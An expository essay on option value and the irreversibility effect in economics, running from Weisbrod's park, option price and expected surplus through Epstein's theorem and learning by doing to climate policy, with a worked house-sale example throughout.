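Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, settled the matter by giving a relationship that covers every case. It uses the *simple option value*, the 1.2 that the chance to sell later is worth to the owner without any news. When the net present value is positive and waiting is the better choice,

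Dixit–Pindyck value = quasi-option value + simple option value − net present value

For the house, that is 4.8 + 1.2 − 3.2 = 2.8. The result is positive whenever the net present value is less than the sum of the two option values, which is Traeger's condition for waiting.

The table shows how the quantities change with the early gain from selling.

| Early gain | Net present value | Simple option value | Quasi-option value | Dixit–Pindyck value | Best choice |
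|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 | Wait |
| 2 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 2.8 | Wait |
| 4 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 0.8 | Wait |
| 7 | 8.2 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 0 | Sell now |

When the early gain is zero, waiting gives up nothing, and the Dixit–Pindyck value equals the quasi-option value. As the gain rises, the Dixit–Pindyck value falls, while the quasi-option value stays at 4.8.

Confusing the two can lead to a wrong decision. In the original example, the net present value is 3.2 and the Dixit–Pindyck value is 2.8. An owner who used 2.8 as the hurdle would sell because 3.2 exceeds it, even though a positive Dixit–Pindyck value already means that she should wait. The correct hurdle is 6, the value of the whole option. The 6 corresponds to the $386 that Pindyck adds to the cost of the widget factory, and the 2.8 to the $86 that the firm gains by waiting.

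The 2015 finance paper describes the distinction in option-trading terms. The Dixit–Pindyck value is an option's *time value*, the amount by which its price exceeds what it would be worth if the holder had to use it now or never. Quasi-option value is the value of a call option or a *put option*, whichever is smaller. A put gives the right to sell at a fixed price, so it pays when values fall. In the house example, a call would pay 10 in the good case and be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A put would pay 12 in the bad case and be worth 0.4 × 12 = 4.8, so the quasi-option value is 4.8. News helps an owner who would otherwise sell by stopping her in the bad case, and helps one who would otherwise stay by prompting her to sell in the good case.

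That paper concludes that quasi-option value has only limited use in applied work. Traeger also thinks the Dixit–Pindyck value is probably the most straightforward guide to a decision, but he sees a use for the other two quantities. They separate what a person gains by learning from what remains of the project if she merely delays it. An adviser needs that breakdown to explain why someone should wait.

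### Oil leases and copper mines

Governments have been slower than companies to apply these ideas. *Patience Is an Economic Virtue* (Livermore, 2013) examines how the US Department of the Interior decides when to lease offshore land for oil drilling. Livermore argues that the department's detailed cost-benefit analyses treat drilling as a now-or-never choice, so they omit what the public could gain by waiting to learn more about oil prices, extraction costs and environmental damage. He finds the same omission in the department's method for judging whether companies have bid enough for a lease. As a result, he argues, drilling starts too early and the public receives too little for its oil.

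Livermore's argument concerns what the department should do. Investments in copper mines can be used to test whether investors already behave as the theory recommends, because they are expensive, hard to reverse and exposed to a volatile price. In *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment*, Harchaoui and Lasserre (2001) compared investments by Canadian copper mines with the trigger price that the theory implies, and found that this price explained both the size and the timing of the investments well. In a 1995 version of the study, they also rejected the ordinary net-present-value rule as an account of the mines' behaviour.

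They made the problem manageable by assuming that only the price of copper was uncertain and that a mine started production as soon as its owner decided to invest. The assumption about construction time matters. In *Investment and Uncertainty With Time to Build*, Marmer and Slade (2018) used data on 441 mines, 353 with known opening dates, to study the opening of copper mines in the United States between 1835 and 1986. They found that greater uncertainty encouraged investment and lowered the trigger price for many mines, the opposite of the standard prediction.

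Their explanation draws on a 1996 model by Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange. A mine takes years to build, so an owner who has not started building when the price of copper rises cannot benefit until long afterwards. The prospect of a price rise therefore makes waiting more costly. A fall in price is also less harmful than in the standard theory, because the owner of a nearly finished mine can postpone its opening, sell it or abandon it. When copper prices fell in early 2013, for example, Chile's copper commission announced the postponement of several mining projects due to open that year.

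Marmer and Slade acknowledge that they had to use imperfect measures of some important variables to cover 150 years. But the earlier research they survey fits the explanation fairly well. Studies of drilling for oil and gas, which takes relatively little time, tend to find that uncertainty discourages investment, although the effect is not always statistically significant. Results for oilfields and condominiums, which take longer to develop, are more mixed.

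Selling a house also takes time, and the owner can often withdraw before she signs a contract. She can prepare and list the house while she is still unsure, and refuse every offer. If she waits until she is certain before calling an agent, she may then be months from a sale. The case for waiting applies to signing the contract, and it may be a reason to start the earlier steps sooner.

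## What is an option worth to someone unsure whether they will ever want it?

The economic debate about options began with people who are unsure whether they will ever want a good, unlike a firm deciding when to open a copper mine, which knows it wants the profit. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, argued that people will pay to keep a good available even though they may never use it, and that markets don't capture this willingness to pay. Economists then argued for about twenty years over whether such people would pay more than the good's expected benefit to them.

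### A park that cannot cover its costs

Weisbrod imagined a private owner of a unique park, such as one with giant sequoias, who can charge each visitor the most that visitor would pay. If the revenue still doesn't cover the running costs, the park should close by the usual test of efficiency. But some people who are not visiting now would pay for the option to visit later, including some who will never go. The owner can't charge them for it, because they have the option for free as long as the park stays open for everyone else. Weisbrod concluded that closing the park could be a mistake, and that a public subsidy might be justified if visitors and potential visitors together valued the park at more than it cost.

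He thought that some such demand exists for every good, but that it matters only when people buy the good rarely and are unsure whether they will buy it, and when restarting production after a closure would be very expensive. The good must also be impossible to store, since otherwise people could buy it now and keep it. His other examples were hospitals and city transport.

*The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Reiling and Anderson, 1980) reviews the dispute that followed. Millard Long replied in 1967 that the availability of close substitutes mattered and rarity of purchase did not. High restarting costs, he argued, only made it more important to decide correctly. He also thought Weisbrod had rediscovered consumer surplus, and called option value "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus". On his view, an analyst should use option value in place of consumer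 surplus and not add the two together.

Cotton Lindsay defended Weisbrod by comparing the payment to an insurance premium. He argued that consumer surplus measures the benefit of something a person consumes now, with certainty, whereas a potential visitor is buying relief from the worry that the park will be gone when they want it.

Reiling and Anderson think option value requires uncertainty about wanting the good. Someone who is sure they will never visit a park would pay nothing for the option to visit, though they might pay to keep the park because they like knowing it exists. Someone who is sure they will visit loses only the surplus from the visit if the park closes. Reiling and Anderson also point out that if a wild valley has an option value, the output of the dam that would flood it may have one too.

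### Option price and option value

The argument between Long and Lindsay is hard to settle without exact definitions. Desvousges, Smith and Fisher (1985), in *Option Price Estimates for Water Quality Improvements*, give a standard one, in which a person has a different utility function for each set of tastes they might turn out to have. Suppose that with probability p₁ the person will want the good and have utility U₁, and with probability p₂ they will not want it and have utility U₂. Their income is Y. The option price, OP, is the payment that makes them equally well off on average with and without access:

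p₁U₁(Y − OP, access) + p₂U₂(Y − OP, access) = p₁U₁(Y, no access) + p₂U₂(Y, no access)

They pay OP whatever their tastes turn out to be. The surplus, by contrast, is what they would pay if they already knew their tastes. For someone who wants the good it is the amount S₁ for which

U₁(Y − S₁, access) = U₁(Y, no access)

and S₂ is the same for someone who does not want it, which is normally zero. Then

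option value = OP − (p₁S₁ + p₂S₂)

Long was therefore right that adding the option price to the expected surplus counts the same benefit twice. Lindsay could still be right that the option price is the larger of the two, if option value is positive.

### The same surplus, with opposite signs

Suppose someone has an income of 100 and their utility is the natural logarithm of their money or its equivalent, which makes them risk-averse. There is a 50% chance that they will want a certain good, in which case access to it would give them a surplus of 40. Their expected surplus is therefore 0.5 × 40 = 20. The option price also depends on how well off they would be if they wanted the good but didn't have it, which these figures don't specify.

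Suppose first that the good is a park. If the person becomes a keen hiker, visiting the park is as good as having 40 more to spend. If the park has closed, they are no worse off than if they had never taken up hiking. Their utility from an income of y is ln(y + 40) if they want the park and have it, and ln(y) otherwise. The option price solves

0.5 ln(140 − OP) + 0.5 ln(100 − OP) = ln(100)

This means that (140 − OP)(100 − OP) = 10,000, so OP is about 18.0. Option value is 18.0 − 20 = −2.0.

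Now suppose that the good is a hospital. If the person falls ill and the hospital is open, it restores them to where they would have been in good health. If it has closed, they are as badly off as if they had lost 40. Their utility is ln(y − 40) if they need the hospital and cannot use it, and ln(y) otherwise. The option price now solves

ln(100 − OP) = 0.5 ln(60) + 0.5 ln(100)

This means that (100 − OP)² = 6,000, so OP is about 22.5 and option value is about +2.5.

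Paying 18.0 for access to the park is a bet, because it replaces a certain 100 with the equivalent of either 122.0 or 82.0. The person needs an average gain of 2.0 to make up for that risk. Paying for the hospital is insurance, since the person would otherwise face 100 or 60 and now has 77.5 whatever happens. They will give up 2.5 on average for that certainty. Larson and McConnell (1988), in *Toward a New Option Value*, prove in general that option value is the risk premium a person attaches to their situation without the good, minus the premium they attach to their situation with it. It is positive if access replaces an uncertain situation with a certain one, and negative if access does the reverse.

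The house sale offers both kinds of option. Suppose the owner has log utility and starts with 100, in the same units as the example, and leave aside the early gain from selling. If she sells now, she will end up with the equivalent of 110, with a probability of 0.6, or 88, with a probability of 0.4. A right to cancel the sale later would turn the 88 into 100. The expected benefit is 4.8, and the most she would pay solves

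0.6 ln(110 − OP) + 0.4 ln(100 − OP) = 0.6 ln(110) + 0.4 ln(88)

which gives about 5.3. If she keeps the house, she has a certain 100, and a right to sell it later on today's terms would let her collect the gain of 10, which has a probability of 0.6. The expected benefit is 6, and she would pay about 5.9. Her doubts about the move are the same in both cases, but only the right to cancel is worth a premium to her.

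### How the proofs came to disagree

Economists reached both answers before they understood why. In 1971 Derek Byerlee used expected utility to analyse the problem and found that a risk-averse person might pay less than the expected surplus, because they could buy the option and then not want the good. In his model, as in the park example, a person who wants the good and cannot have it is no worse off than before. Reiling and Anderson object that this assumption removes much of the reason to buy an option.

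Charles Cicchetti and Myrick Freeman made a similar objection in the same year, saying that Byerlee had left out the loss to someone who declines the option and later wants the good. They concluded that option value is always positive for a risk-averse person who is unsure of their future demand. If so, a cost-benefit analysis that counts only expected surplus will undervalue a wild place, and the error could be large where many people each have a small chance of visiting.

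Schmalensee (1972), in *Option demand and consumer's surplus*, allowed for any number of possible future tastes and incomes. He found instead that option value could be positive, negative or zero, depending on a person's preferences and circumstances. He also showed that it must be zero if people can insure at fair odds against every outcome, including changes in their own tastes, though nobody sells insurance against such changes. In the park example, a person with this insurance could turn the 140 or 100 into a certain 120, and would pay exactly 20 for access.

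Anderson (1980), in *A Note on Option Value and the Expected Value of Consumer's Surplus*, explained the conflict. His argument uses the *marginal utility of income*, the extra utility a person gets from one more unit of money. If M₁ and M₂ are its values for each set of tastes, when the person has access and has paid the option price, then diminishing marginal utility implies that

p₁M₁(OP − S₁) + p₂M₂(OP − S₂) ≥ 0

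If M₁ and M₂ are equal, they cancel, and the option price is at least as large as the expected surplus. If they differ, the inequality does not determine whether the option price or the expected surplus is larger.

Cicchetti and Freeman had made them equal through two assumptions. They stated that a person with access to the good is equally well off whether or not they turn out to want it, and their diagram implied that income is the same in both cases. The hospital example satisfies both assumptions. In the park example, money is worth about 50% more to the person if they don't become a hiker, because they then have only 82.0, compared with the equivalent of 122.0 if they do. They pay the same option price in either case, including the one where losing money hurts more.

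Anderson accepted that Cicchetti and Freeman's proof was correct given its assumptions, but thought it had little practical use. Their option in effect guarantees its buyer a particular level of well-being, which very few real investments do. A hospital does not restore every patient to full health, and a park cannot make a keen hiker and someone indifferent to hiking equally happy.

### Which number should a planner use?

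The option price is the most a person would pay for an option before learning whether they will want to use it. Schmalensee recommended expected surplus as the best practical approximation to the option price, accepting that it would sometimes be too high and sometimes too low. Peter Bohm replied in 1975 that a planner could hope to measure only the option price, because nobody knows the probability that each person will come to want a good.

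*A Time-Sequenced Approach to the Analysis of Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) explains why the sign of option value still matters. Surveys of option prices are expensive, and expected surplus is often easier to estimate. If option value were always positive, any project that passed a test based on expected surplus would also pass the correct test. Planners can't use this shortcut without knowing the sign. They also can't assume that the errors will cancel out over many projects, because, as *On Supply Side Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi and Myers, 1989) observes, a bias of unknown direction is not the same as a random one.

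In 1981, Daniel Graham asked instead how people could pay for a project. He considered every combination of payments, including payments that depend on what happens, that would leave a person as well off as without the project. The option price is the combination in which the person pays the same whatever happens. His 1984 reply to critics, *Cost-Benefit Analysis under Uncertainty*, restates which measure fits which risk. If similar people all face the same risk, such as a dry year, and the project's cost is certain, the right measure is the option price. If each person's risk is separate, the right measure is the combination with the largest expected value. The government can rely on that expected value because the differences between people almost cancel out in a large population.

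Graham's result shows when Weisbrod was right about the park. Suppose many people each have a separate, even chance of wanting a good, as in the two examples. Users can pay at most 40 each, or 20 per head of population. In the hospital example, everyone would rather pay a flat 22.5 than lose the hospital, so one that costs 21 per head is worth keeping even though patients' fees could not cover it. In the park example, the combination of payments with the largest expected value charges hikers 40 and everyone else nothing, which also comes to 20 per head. A park that costs 21 per head is therefore not worth keeping on these grounds. If it costs 19 per head, a flat tax would leave people worse off than having no park, but an entry fee of 38 would cover the cost and leave each hiker slightly better off.

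All this assumes that people bear the risk themselves. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind showed in 1970 that the cost of a public project's risk almost disappears when enough people share it, which would remove the reason for a premium. Schmalensee objected that the benefits of public projects usually go to a small part of the population. An individual deciding about their own house or career has nobody to share the risk with, so option value could still be positive or negative for them.

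### When the supply is uncertain

In 1982, Richard Bishop identified a case in which option value is always positive for a risk-averse person. The person is sure they want a good but unsure whether it will be available, and a project would guarantee it. Because their tastes are fixed, there is no need to compare what money is worth to them under two different sets of tastes.

Suppose the person in the park example is already a keen hiker, and the park has an even chance of closing unless they pay to protect it. Without protection, they have an even chance of 140 or 100. With it, they are certain of 140. They would pay about 21.7 for this protection, which is more than its expected benefit of 20, whereas the person unsure of their tastes valued the park at less than its expected benefit.

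Freeman pointed out in 1985 that Bishop had considered only one type of project. A project can also introduce a risk, for example by offering an even chance of a park where there was none. The hiker would pay about 18.0 for that chance, less than the expected 20. Freeman concluded that option value can be positive or negative for such projects, since access can also change how much a person values money.

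Larson and McConnell doubt that Bishop's case applies much to wild places. At Hells Canyon, everyone knew a dam would destroy the gorge, but they were unsure how much people would later want it. Under that kind of uncertainty, option value can be positive or negative.

### What surveys have found

The best-known attempt to measure option value concerned the Monongahela River in Pennsylvania. In November and December 1981, interviewers working for Desvousges and colleagues visited 393 households in and around Pittsburgh and obtained 301 usable interviews. They asked how much people would pay each year, through taxes and higher prices, to keep the river clean enough for boating, to make it clean enough for game fish, and then to make it clean enough for swimming. The answers were estimates of option price. To find option value, the researchers subtracted the part of each amount that people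 said was for their own expected use of the river.

Kevin Boyle, Daniel McCollum and Mario Teisl reviewed the results in a chapter of *Benefits and Costs in Natural Resource Planning* (Rettig, 1992). Option value was 14% to 78% of the option price for people who used the river, and about 100% for people who did not. They suspected that these figures were too high. Respondents would have had to calculate an expected surplus in their heads without being told to, and each group of river users in the experiment had fewer than 20 people.

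A rough calculation supports their suspicion. The average income in the sample was about $19,500. If a person with that income and log utility faced an even chance of losing something worth $50 to them, they would pay less than two cents above the expected loss of $25 to avoid the risk. Risk aversion can add a noticeable premium only when a large share of a person's income is at stake, as in the hospital example. The amounts respondents did not assign to their own use may have reflected other motives, such as wanting the river clean for its own sake.

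The question format also affected the answers. Some respondents named an amount unaided, others chose one from a card, and the rest took part in a bidding game that started at $25 or $125. Of the 301 people, 108 offered nothing, 58 of them because they rejected the question or the method of payment.

Other studies have not settled the size of option value. Douglas Larson estimated it for visits to old-growth forests from what people spent on travel, and found it was less than $1, or under 1% of the option price. In Colorado, Douglas Greenley, Richard Walsh and Robert Young asked people what they would pay to postpone mining that would pollute rivers, and reported in 1981 that the results confirmed Weisbrod's proposal. Boyle and colleagues think the question measured option price. People were also told they would know more by the time they had to decide, which brings in quasi-option value.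 Boyle and colleagues ran their own survey in Maine, where 66,171 residents had applied for 900 permits to hunt moose, but their results were inconclusive.

British transport planners treat option value cautiously. The Department for Transport's guidance, *TAG Unit A4.1 Social Impact Appraisal*, describes it as what people would pay for a service beyond its expected use, "as a sort of insurance". For example, a car owner may like having a railway nearby in case the car is unavailable. This case is closer to the hospital than to the park, because being stranded is worse than not needing to travel. The guidance recommends monetary estimates only for local rail stations and good local bus services, and keeps them out of the central estimate of a scheme's value.

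### Paying for the chance to change one's mind

If someone might want a thing one day, keeping it available is worth its expected benefit to them, which is the chance that they will want it times what it would then be worth. Paying more than that is justified only if going without it would leave them worse off than if they had never wanted it, and the loss would be large relative to their means. Expecting to learn more before deciding is a separate reason to keep an option open, because it raises the expected benefit itself.

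Suppose an AI assistant is booking a $300 flight for a user who has a 10% chance of deciding not to go. A refundable ticket costs $60 more. The expected refund is $30, and risk aversion adds only about eight cents to its value, assuming log utility and an income of $50,000. To justify buying the refundable ticket, the assistant would need more than the user's indecision, such as evidence that the chance of cancelling is above 20%.

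## When does expecting to learn more not favour the reversible choice?

Expecting to learn more makes an open option more valuable, but that alone does not determine what to do today. Quasi-option value measures what new information is worth to an owner who has already chosen to keep her house. The irreversibility effect is the claim that expecting new information should move her initial decision towards the more reversible choice. This claim can be false even though quasi-option value is never negative.

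### Why an all-or-nothing choice is safe

The irreversibility effect always holds when the choice is all or nothing, one option is permanent, and the news arrives whatever the owner does. Expecting news then doesn't change the value of selling now and cannot lower the value of keeping the house, so an owner who would keep it without expecting news will also keep it when she expects some. Epstein gave this proof in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) and called it trivial.

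Many choices, however, are matters of degree, such as how much of one's savings to spend. According to Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value*, some results about quasi-option value need modifying when development can be set at any level from none to full. Epstein had already found the condition that determines whether expecting to learn more raises or lowers the level chosen.

### Epstein's theorem

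Someone chooses an amount x today, such as how much land to develop. She then receives a signal about some unknown facts, revises her beliefs and makes a second choice, y. Her beliefs p are a list of probabilities, one for each possible state of the world z₁, z₂ and so on. Given x and p, the best she can expect is

J(x, p) = max over y of Σ pᵢ U(x, y, zᵢ)

Let Jₓ be the marginal value of x, which is how much J changes when x rises slightly. Epstein proved that:

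- if Jₓ is concave in p (the reverse of convex), better information lowers the best x;
- if Jₓ is convex in p, better information raises the best x;
- if Jₓ is neither, better information can move x in either direction, depending on the details.

The reason is again Jensen's inequality. Better information spreads a person's possible later beliefs further apart, while their average stays at what she believes today. This raises the average of a convex function of those beliefs and lowers the average of a concave one.

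To apply this to the house, suppose the owner can sell any share x of the property, and every gain and loss is proportional to x. Let p be her belief that selling would turn out well. Having sold everything is then worth 10p − 12(1 − p) = 22p − 12 on average in the second period. If this is positive, she will sell the rest anyway, so it makes no difference how much she has sold already. If it is negative, she will regret every part she has sold. Therefore

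Jₓ = min(0, 22p − 12)

As p increases, Jₓ rises in a straight line from −12 to zero at a p of about 0.55 and then stays at zero, so it is concave. Without news, her belief stays at 0.6, where Jₓ is 0, so the early gain of 2 makes every share worth selling now. With full news, her belief will move to 1 with probability 0.6 or to 0 with probability 0.4, so the average of Jₓ is 0.4 × (−12) = −4.8. The early gain is too small to offset this, so she should sell nothing. Because the benefits are linear, the best share is always all or none, as in Arrow and Fisher's model.

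Expecting to learn more can still favour the reversible choice when benefits are curved. Epstein considers a planner who can pave any part of some farmland now and more of it later, but can never turn a road back into a farm. The planner should pave less now when expecting to learn more, because today's roads affect the next period only by limiting what the planner can choose then. Not all extra information has this effect. Being able to tell two possible reports apart would not change how much to pave today if either report would make the planner wish for more farmland than is left.

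### When learning encourages spending

Expecting to learn more may not favour the reversible choice when today's choice also changes how well off the person will be later. In Epstein's example of saving, spending is the irreversible choice because the money is gone, so a saver who expects to learn about investment returns might seem to have a reason to spend less today.

Suppose the owner has sold the house and has 100 to live on over three periods. Savings earn nothing between the first period and the second. Money she carries from the second period to the third will either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal probability. She may or may not learn which before deciding how much to spend in the second period. The table shows how much she should save in the first period for different values of her *relative risk aversion*, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to her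 as she gets richer. A value of 1 corresponds to log utility.

| Relative risk aversion | Savings if she expects no news | Savings if she expects news |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.9 | 73.8 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 71.1 | 70.3 |

News lets her use her savings better, which is a reason to save more, but it also makes her better off in the future, so she can afford to spend more now. The first effect is stronger when relative risk aversion is below 1, and the second when it is above 1. The differences here are small, but in the last row the prospect of news moves her towards the irreversible choice.

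Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found a similar dividing line when they asked whether people should use less of a product that might be toxic today because scientists are expected to learn more about the damage. People benefit from using the product now, but part of what they use remains harmful in the next period, when scientists will know more.

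The answer depends on two properties of the utility function v. *Absolute risk aversion* is A = −v″/v′, and *absolute prudence* is P = −v‴/v″, which measures how strongly a person saves in response to a riskier future. For small risks, and for risks with only two possible outcomes, Gollier and colleagues show that better information reduces early use if and only if

P ≥ 2A

at every level of consumption. If relative risk aversion is a constant γ and consumption is c, then A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, so the condition requires γ to be at most 1. Outside a particular family of utility functions, which includes this one, no attitude to risk guarantees the result for every possible risk.

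That condition applies even if people can clean up the product freely. Gollier and colleagues then add the constraint that people cannot remove the product faster than it decays. In a numerical example with γ = 0.5, better information cuts early use from 10 to 4 without the constraint, and from 10 to less than 2 with it. With γ = 2, better information increases early use without the constraint, but with it the two effects conflict, and early use falls at some levels of information and rises at others.

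It is hard to check whether real people satisfy the condition. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, and note that γ would have to be about 30 to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe assets. At that level, expecting to learn more would be a reason to use more of the product now. They present the irreversible build-up of pollution as one application, but in climate policy the spending that prevents pollution can be irreversible too.

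### How often does the effect survive?

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that economists have made the effect look more fragile than it is. In another of Epstein's examples, a firm orders machines now and hires workers later, when it knows more about its product's price. Expecting better information can lead the firm to order fewer machines or more. Narain and colleagues reply that fewer machines are not always the more flexible choice. A small stock leaves the firm the widest range of possible output if workers can easily replace machines, but a large stock does if they cannot. In both cases, expecting better information leads the firm towards the stock that gives it the wider range.

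This argument preserves the effect by measuring flexibility by the firm's possible output instead of its remaining choices. That is sensible, since the firm cares about output, but nobody can then identify the flexible choice without knowing the technology.

Narain and colleagues accept that the saving example is a real exception, but dispute its cause. In Epstein's model, a single number represents both dislike of risk and dislike of uneven consumption over time. When they separated the two in simulations, learning reduced saving only if the person was unwilling to move consumption between periods. High risk aversion alone did not produce the exception. They consider the exception a special case because cost-benefit analysis normally adds up benefits over time. It may be less unusual in private life, where a good year does not always make up for a bad one.

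They also argue that the prudence condition is sufficient for the effect but not necessary. This is right when Jₓ is neither convex nor concave, because a particular piece of news may still favour caution. But if γ is above 1 and people can clean up freely, Jₓ is convex, and Epstein's theorem implies that better information increases early use.

Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, derived a necessary and sufficient condition that applies directly to a model's basic assumptions, and found that the effect of future information is generically ambiguous. They also identified every type of model that gives a clear answer. These exceptions include all the classic models in the literature.

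De Lara (2018), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, sets out a more intuitive test. A person who expects news maximises what she would maximise without it, plus the value of the news, which depends on her first step. If that value falls steadily as the first step gets larger, she should take a smaller step than she would without news. In the divisible house example, full news is worth 4.8 × (1 − x), so it favours keeping the house. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* likewise concludes that the effect holds if the value of information increases with flexibility. The saver with a relative risk aversion of 2 fails this test because news is worth more to her, in utility terms, when she has saved little, since mistakes then reduce her utility more.

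### When only acting teaches

Expecting to learn more can also favour the irreversible step when taking that step produces the information. Myrick Freeman raised this objection to Arrow and Fisher, as did J. R. Miller and Frank Lad independently. In *The quasi-option value of irreversible development* (Freeman, 1984), the decision-maker can get the relevant information only by undertaking some development.

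In their reply, Fisher and Hanemann agree that learning from development strengthens the case for some development. But they ask how much development is needed, and whether it is the only source of information, as it may be for oil but usually is not for wild plants. Studying the plants is worthwhile only if the information is worth more than the study costs, but whether to study them is a separate decision from whether to develop.

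Suppose the owner can learn how a move would turn out only by living elsewhere. If she stays, she will learn nothing, so keeping the house is worth 1.2. Selling is still worth 3.2, so she should sell. She no longer has a reason to wait, although the sale is as irreversible as before and she is just as uncertain.

But she may be able to leave without selling, by renting out the house and spending a year in the other city. If she learns everything in that year, she can then sell in the good case and move back in the bad one. The trial is worth 6 minus its cost in money and disruption, on top of the early gain she gives up. It is better than selling if it costs less than 2.8, and better than staying if it costs less than 4.8.

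A trial that teaches her less is worth less. Suppose its verdict is correct with probability a, whichever outcome is the true one, and she follows it. The trial is then worth

0.6a × 10 − 0.4(1 − a) × 12 = 10.8a − 4.8

before its cost. At 80% accuracy, this is 3.84, so the trial must cost less than 0.64 to be better than selling. Below about 74%, she should sell immediately even if the trial is free, because waiting for its verdict means giving up the early gain. A year in a rented flat, without friends or a permanent job, might be a poor guide to a settled life there. The year might also change what she values, which is different from teaching her what she already valued.

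### How large should a trial be?

Freeman assumed that any development at all, however small, produces the information. Return to the divisible house, and suppose that selling any part of the property, such as a strip of garden, would teach the owner how she would feel about selling all of it. If she sells a share x now, her plan is worth

2x + 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12x = 6 − 2.8x

She should therefore sell the smallest possible strip, for a total of almost 6. Selling everything is worth 3.2, and selling nothing, without learning anything, is worth 1.2.

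If instead her chance of learning the truth equals the share she sells, the plan is worth 1.2 + 6.8x − 4.8x². The best share is then about 71%, which makes the plan worth about 3.6. She learns by acting in both cases, but her best choice is a token trial in the first and selling most of the property in the second. Fisher and Hanemann make the same point about development, where the right amount depends on how quickly further development stops yielding new information.

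Learning can also continue for years. *An Irreversible Investment Problem with a Learning-by-Doing Feature* (Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues, 2024) studies an investor who can increase a stake in a project but never reduce it. The project is either good or bad, and a larger stake gives the investor clearer information about which it is. A firm that builds more wind turbines, for example, learns faster about their output and maintenance costs.

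Under certain conditions on how fast learning improves, the best plan is to invest gradually, adding to the stake whenever confidence in the project reaches a new high. In one example, an investor with a small stake should add to it even though the project's expected value is still negative, because faster learning is worth more than the expected loss. The standard real-options trigger for investing, which is always above the project's cost, is derived by assuming that information arrives at the same rate whether or not anyone invests.

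### Undoing a step at a cost

So far, the owner could never buy back what she had sold. Suppose now that the buyer would sell her the house back, at a total cost to her of R, and that she will know by the start of the second period how the move has turned out. If it goes badly, she can pay R instead of losing 12. Selling now is then worth

2 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.4R = 8 − 0.4R

provided R is no more than 12. Waiting is worth 6, so she should sell now if buying the house back would cost less than 5. She can therefore be right to take a step that would be expensive to undo.

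The prospect of news can even make someone more willing to take such a step. Suppose the good outcome has a probability of 0.2, the early gain is 4.5 and R is 5. Without news, she would expect to regret the sale and would buy the house back, so selling is worth 4.5 − 5 = −0.5. Keeping the house is worth 0, so she should keep it. With news, selling is worth 4.5 + 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = 2.5, while keeping is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so she should sell. The news helps her more if she has sold, because it may save her from buying the house back unnecessarily.

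Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, examines the same problem for choices of degree. If the cost of restoring a resource is proportional to the amount restored, Jₓ is neither convex nor concave, and no general rule determines which way better information moves today's choice. If the cost starts from almost nothing and rises smoothly, he finds that the irreversibility effect holds. So even when a person can undo a step, the direction in which better information moves the choice can depend on whether undoing a little of the step costs almost nothing.

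### When nobody knows whether a step is reversible

People often do not know whether they will be able to undo a change. Mäler models this by giving the change some probability of being permanent and otherwise letting people reverse it freely. The best amount of development then lies between the amounts that would be best if they knew the change was reversible and if they knew it was permanent, and it falls as the probability of permanence rises.

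Let s be the probability that the owner could not get the house back after selling it. Selling now is worth 8 if she could get it back at no cost and 3.2 if she could not get it back, so on average it is worth 8 − 4.8s. Waiting is worth 6, so she should wait if s is more than about 0.42 and sell now if it is less. She would be too cautious if she treated every step that might be permanent as permanent, and too bold if she assumed she could always go back.

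If s is 0.5, selling now is worth 5.6 and waiting is worth 6, so without further information she should wait. But suppose she can first get a firm answer from the buyer about selling the house back. If the answer is yes, she sells now, which is worth 8, and if it is no, she waits, which is worth 6. The average is 7, so the answer is worth 1 to her, or half the early gain from selling, even though she learns nothing from it about whether she would be happy to have moved.

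## What if waiting closes options too?

The house example assumes that the owner can put off the sale and still find a buyer in the next period, but real buyers can leave. Arrow, Fisher and Henry could safely assume that a dam could be built later, because a gorge that suits a dam this year will still suit one next year. In many other decisions, doing nothing also has permanent effects, so neither choice can be treated as the reversible one. Economists met this problem when they turned from dams to the climate.

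### Two irreversible choices at once

A government deciding whether to cut greenhouse gas emissions cannot keep every option open. If it waits, the gases accumulate. Narain and Fisher (1999), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming*, cite an estimate that 13–18% of the carbon dioxide people emit will stay in the atmosphere for several thousand years, while the rest decays over centuries. If the government acts, it spends money on equipment such as cleaner power stations and cannot get that money back if warming proves harmless.

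*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) examines this tension. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less today in case the damage turns out to be severe, but it may also want to invest less in pollution control in case the equipment turns out to be a waste. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) points out that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis makes early action look too attractive by ignoring that the spending can't be recovered, and not attractive enough by ignoring that the damage is permanent.

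In *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), Kolstad estimated the size of each effect using a numerical model of economic growth and climate. The build-up of gases had no significant effect on how much to cut emissions now, and the irrecoverable spending had a small one. He suggested that a temporary carbon tax might be better than a permanent one because it could preserve more flexibility. The build-up of gases has a weak effect because a society that learns that warming is dangerous can usually make up for past emissions by cutting future ones harder. Past emissions restrict it only if it would then want to remove gas faster than it can.

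Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, examined economists' argument that the irreversibility effect is a reason for stronger action on climate. They showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem cannot establish whether expecting better information should raise or lower emissions today. They derived a different condition under which the effect holds. But when they added uncertainty and learning to an existing numerical model, for most parameter values a society expecting better information should cut emissions less now.

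Narain and Fisher found the opposite, that the accumulation of gases mattered more than the irrecoverable spending. But their model doesn't include learning. The only uncertainty is whether a catastrophe will strike, and once it does, nobody can do anything about it. Their companion numerical model did include learning, and in that model the irrecoverable spending had a much stronger effect than the accumulation of gases.

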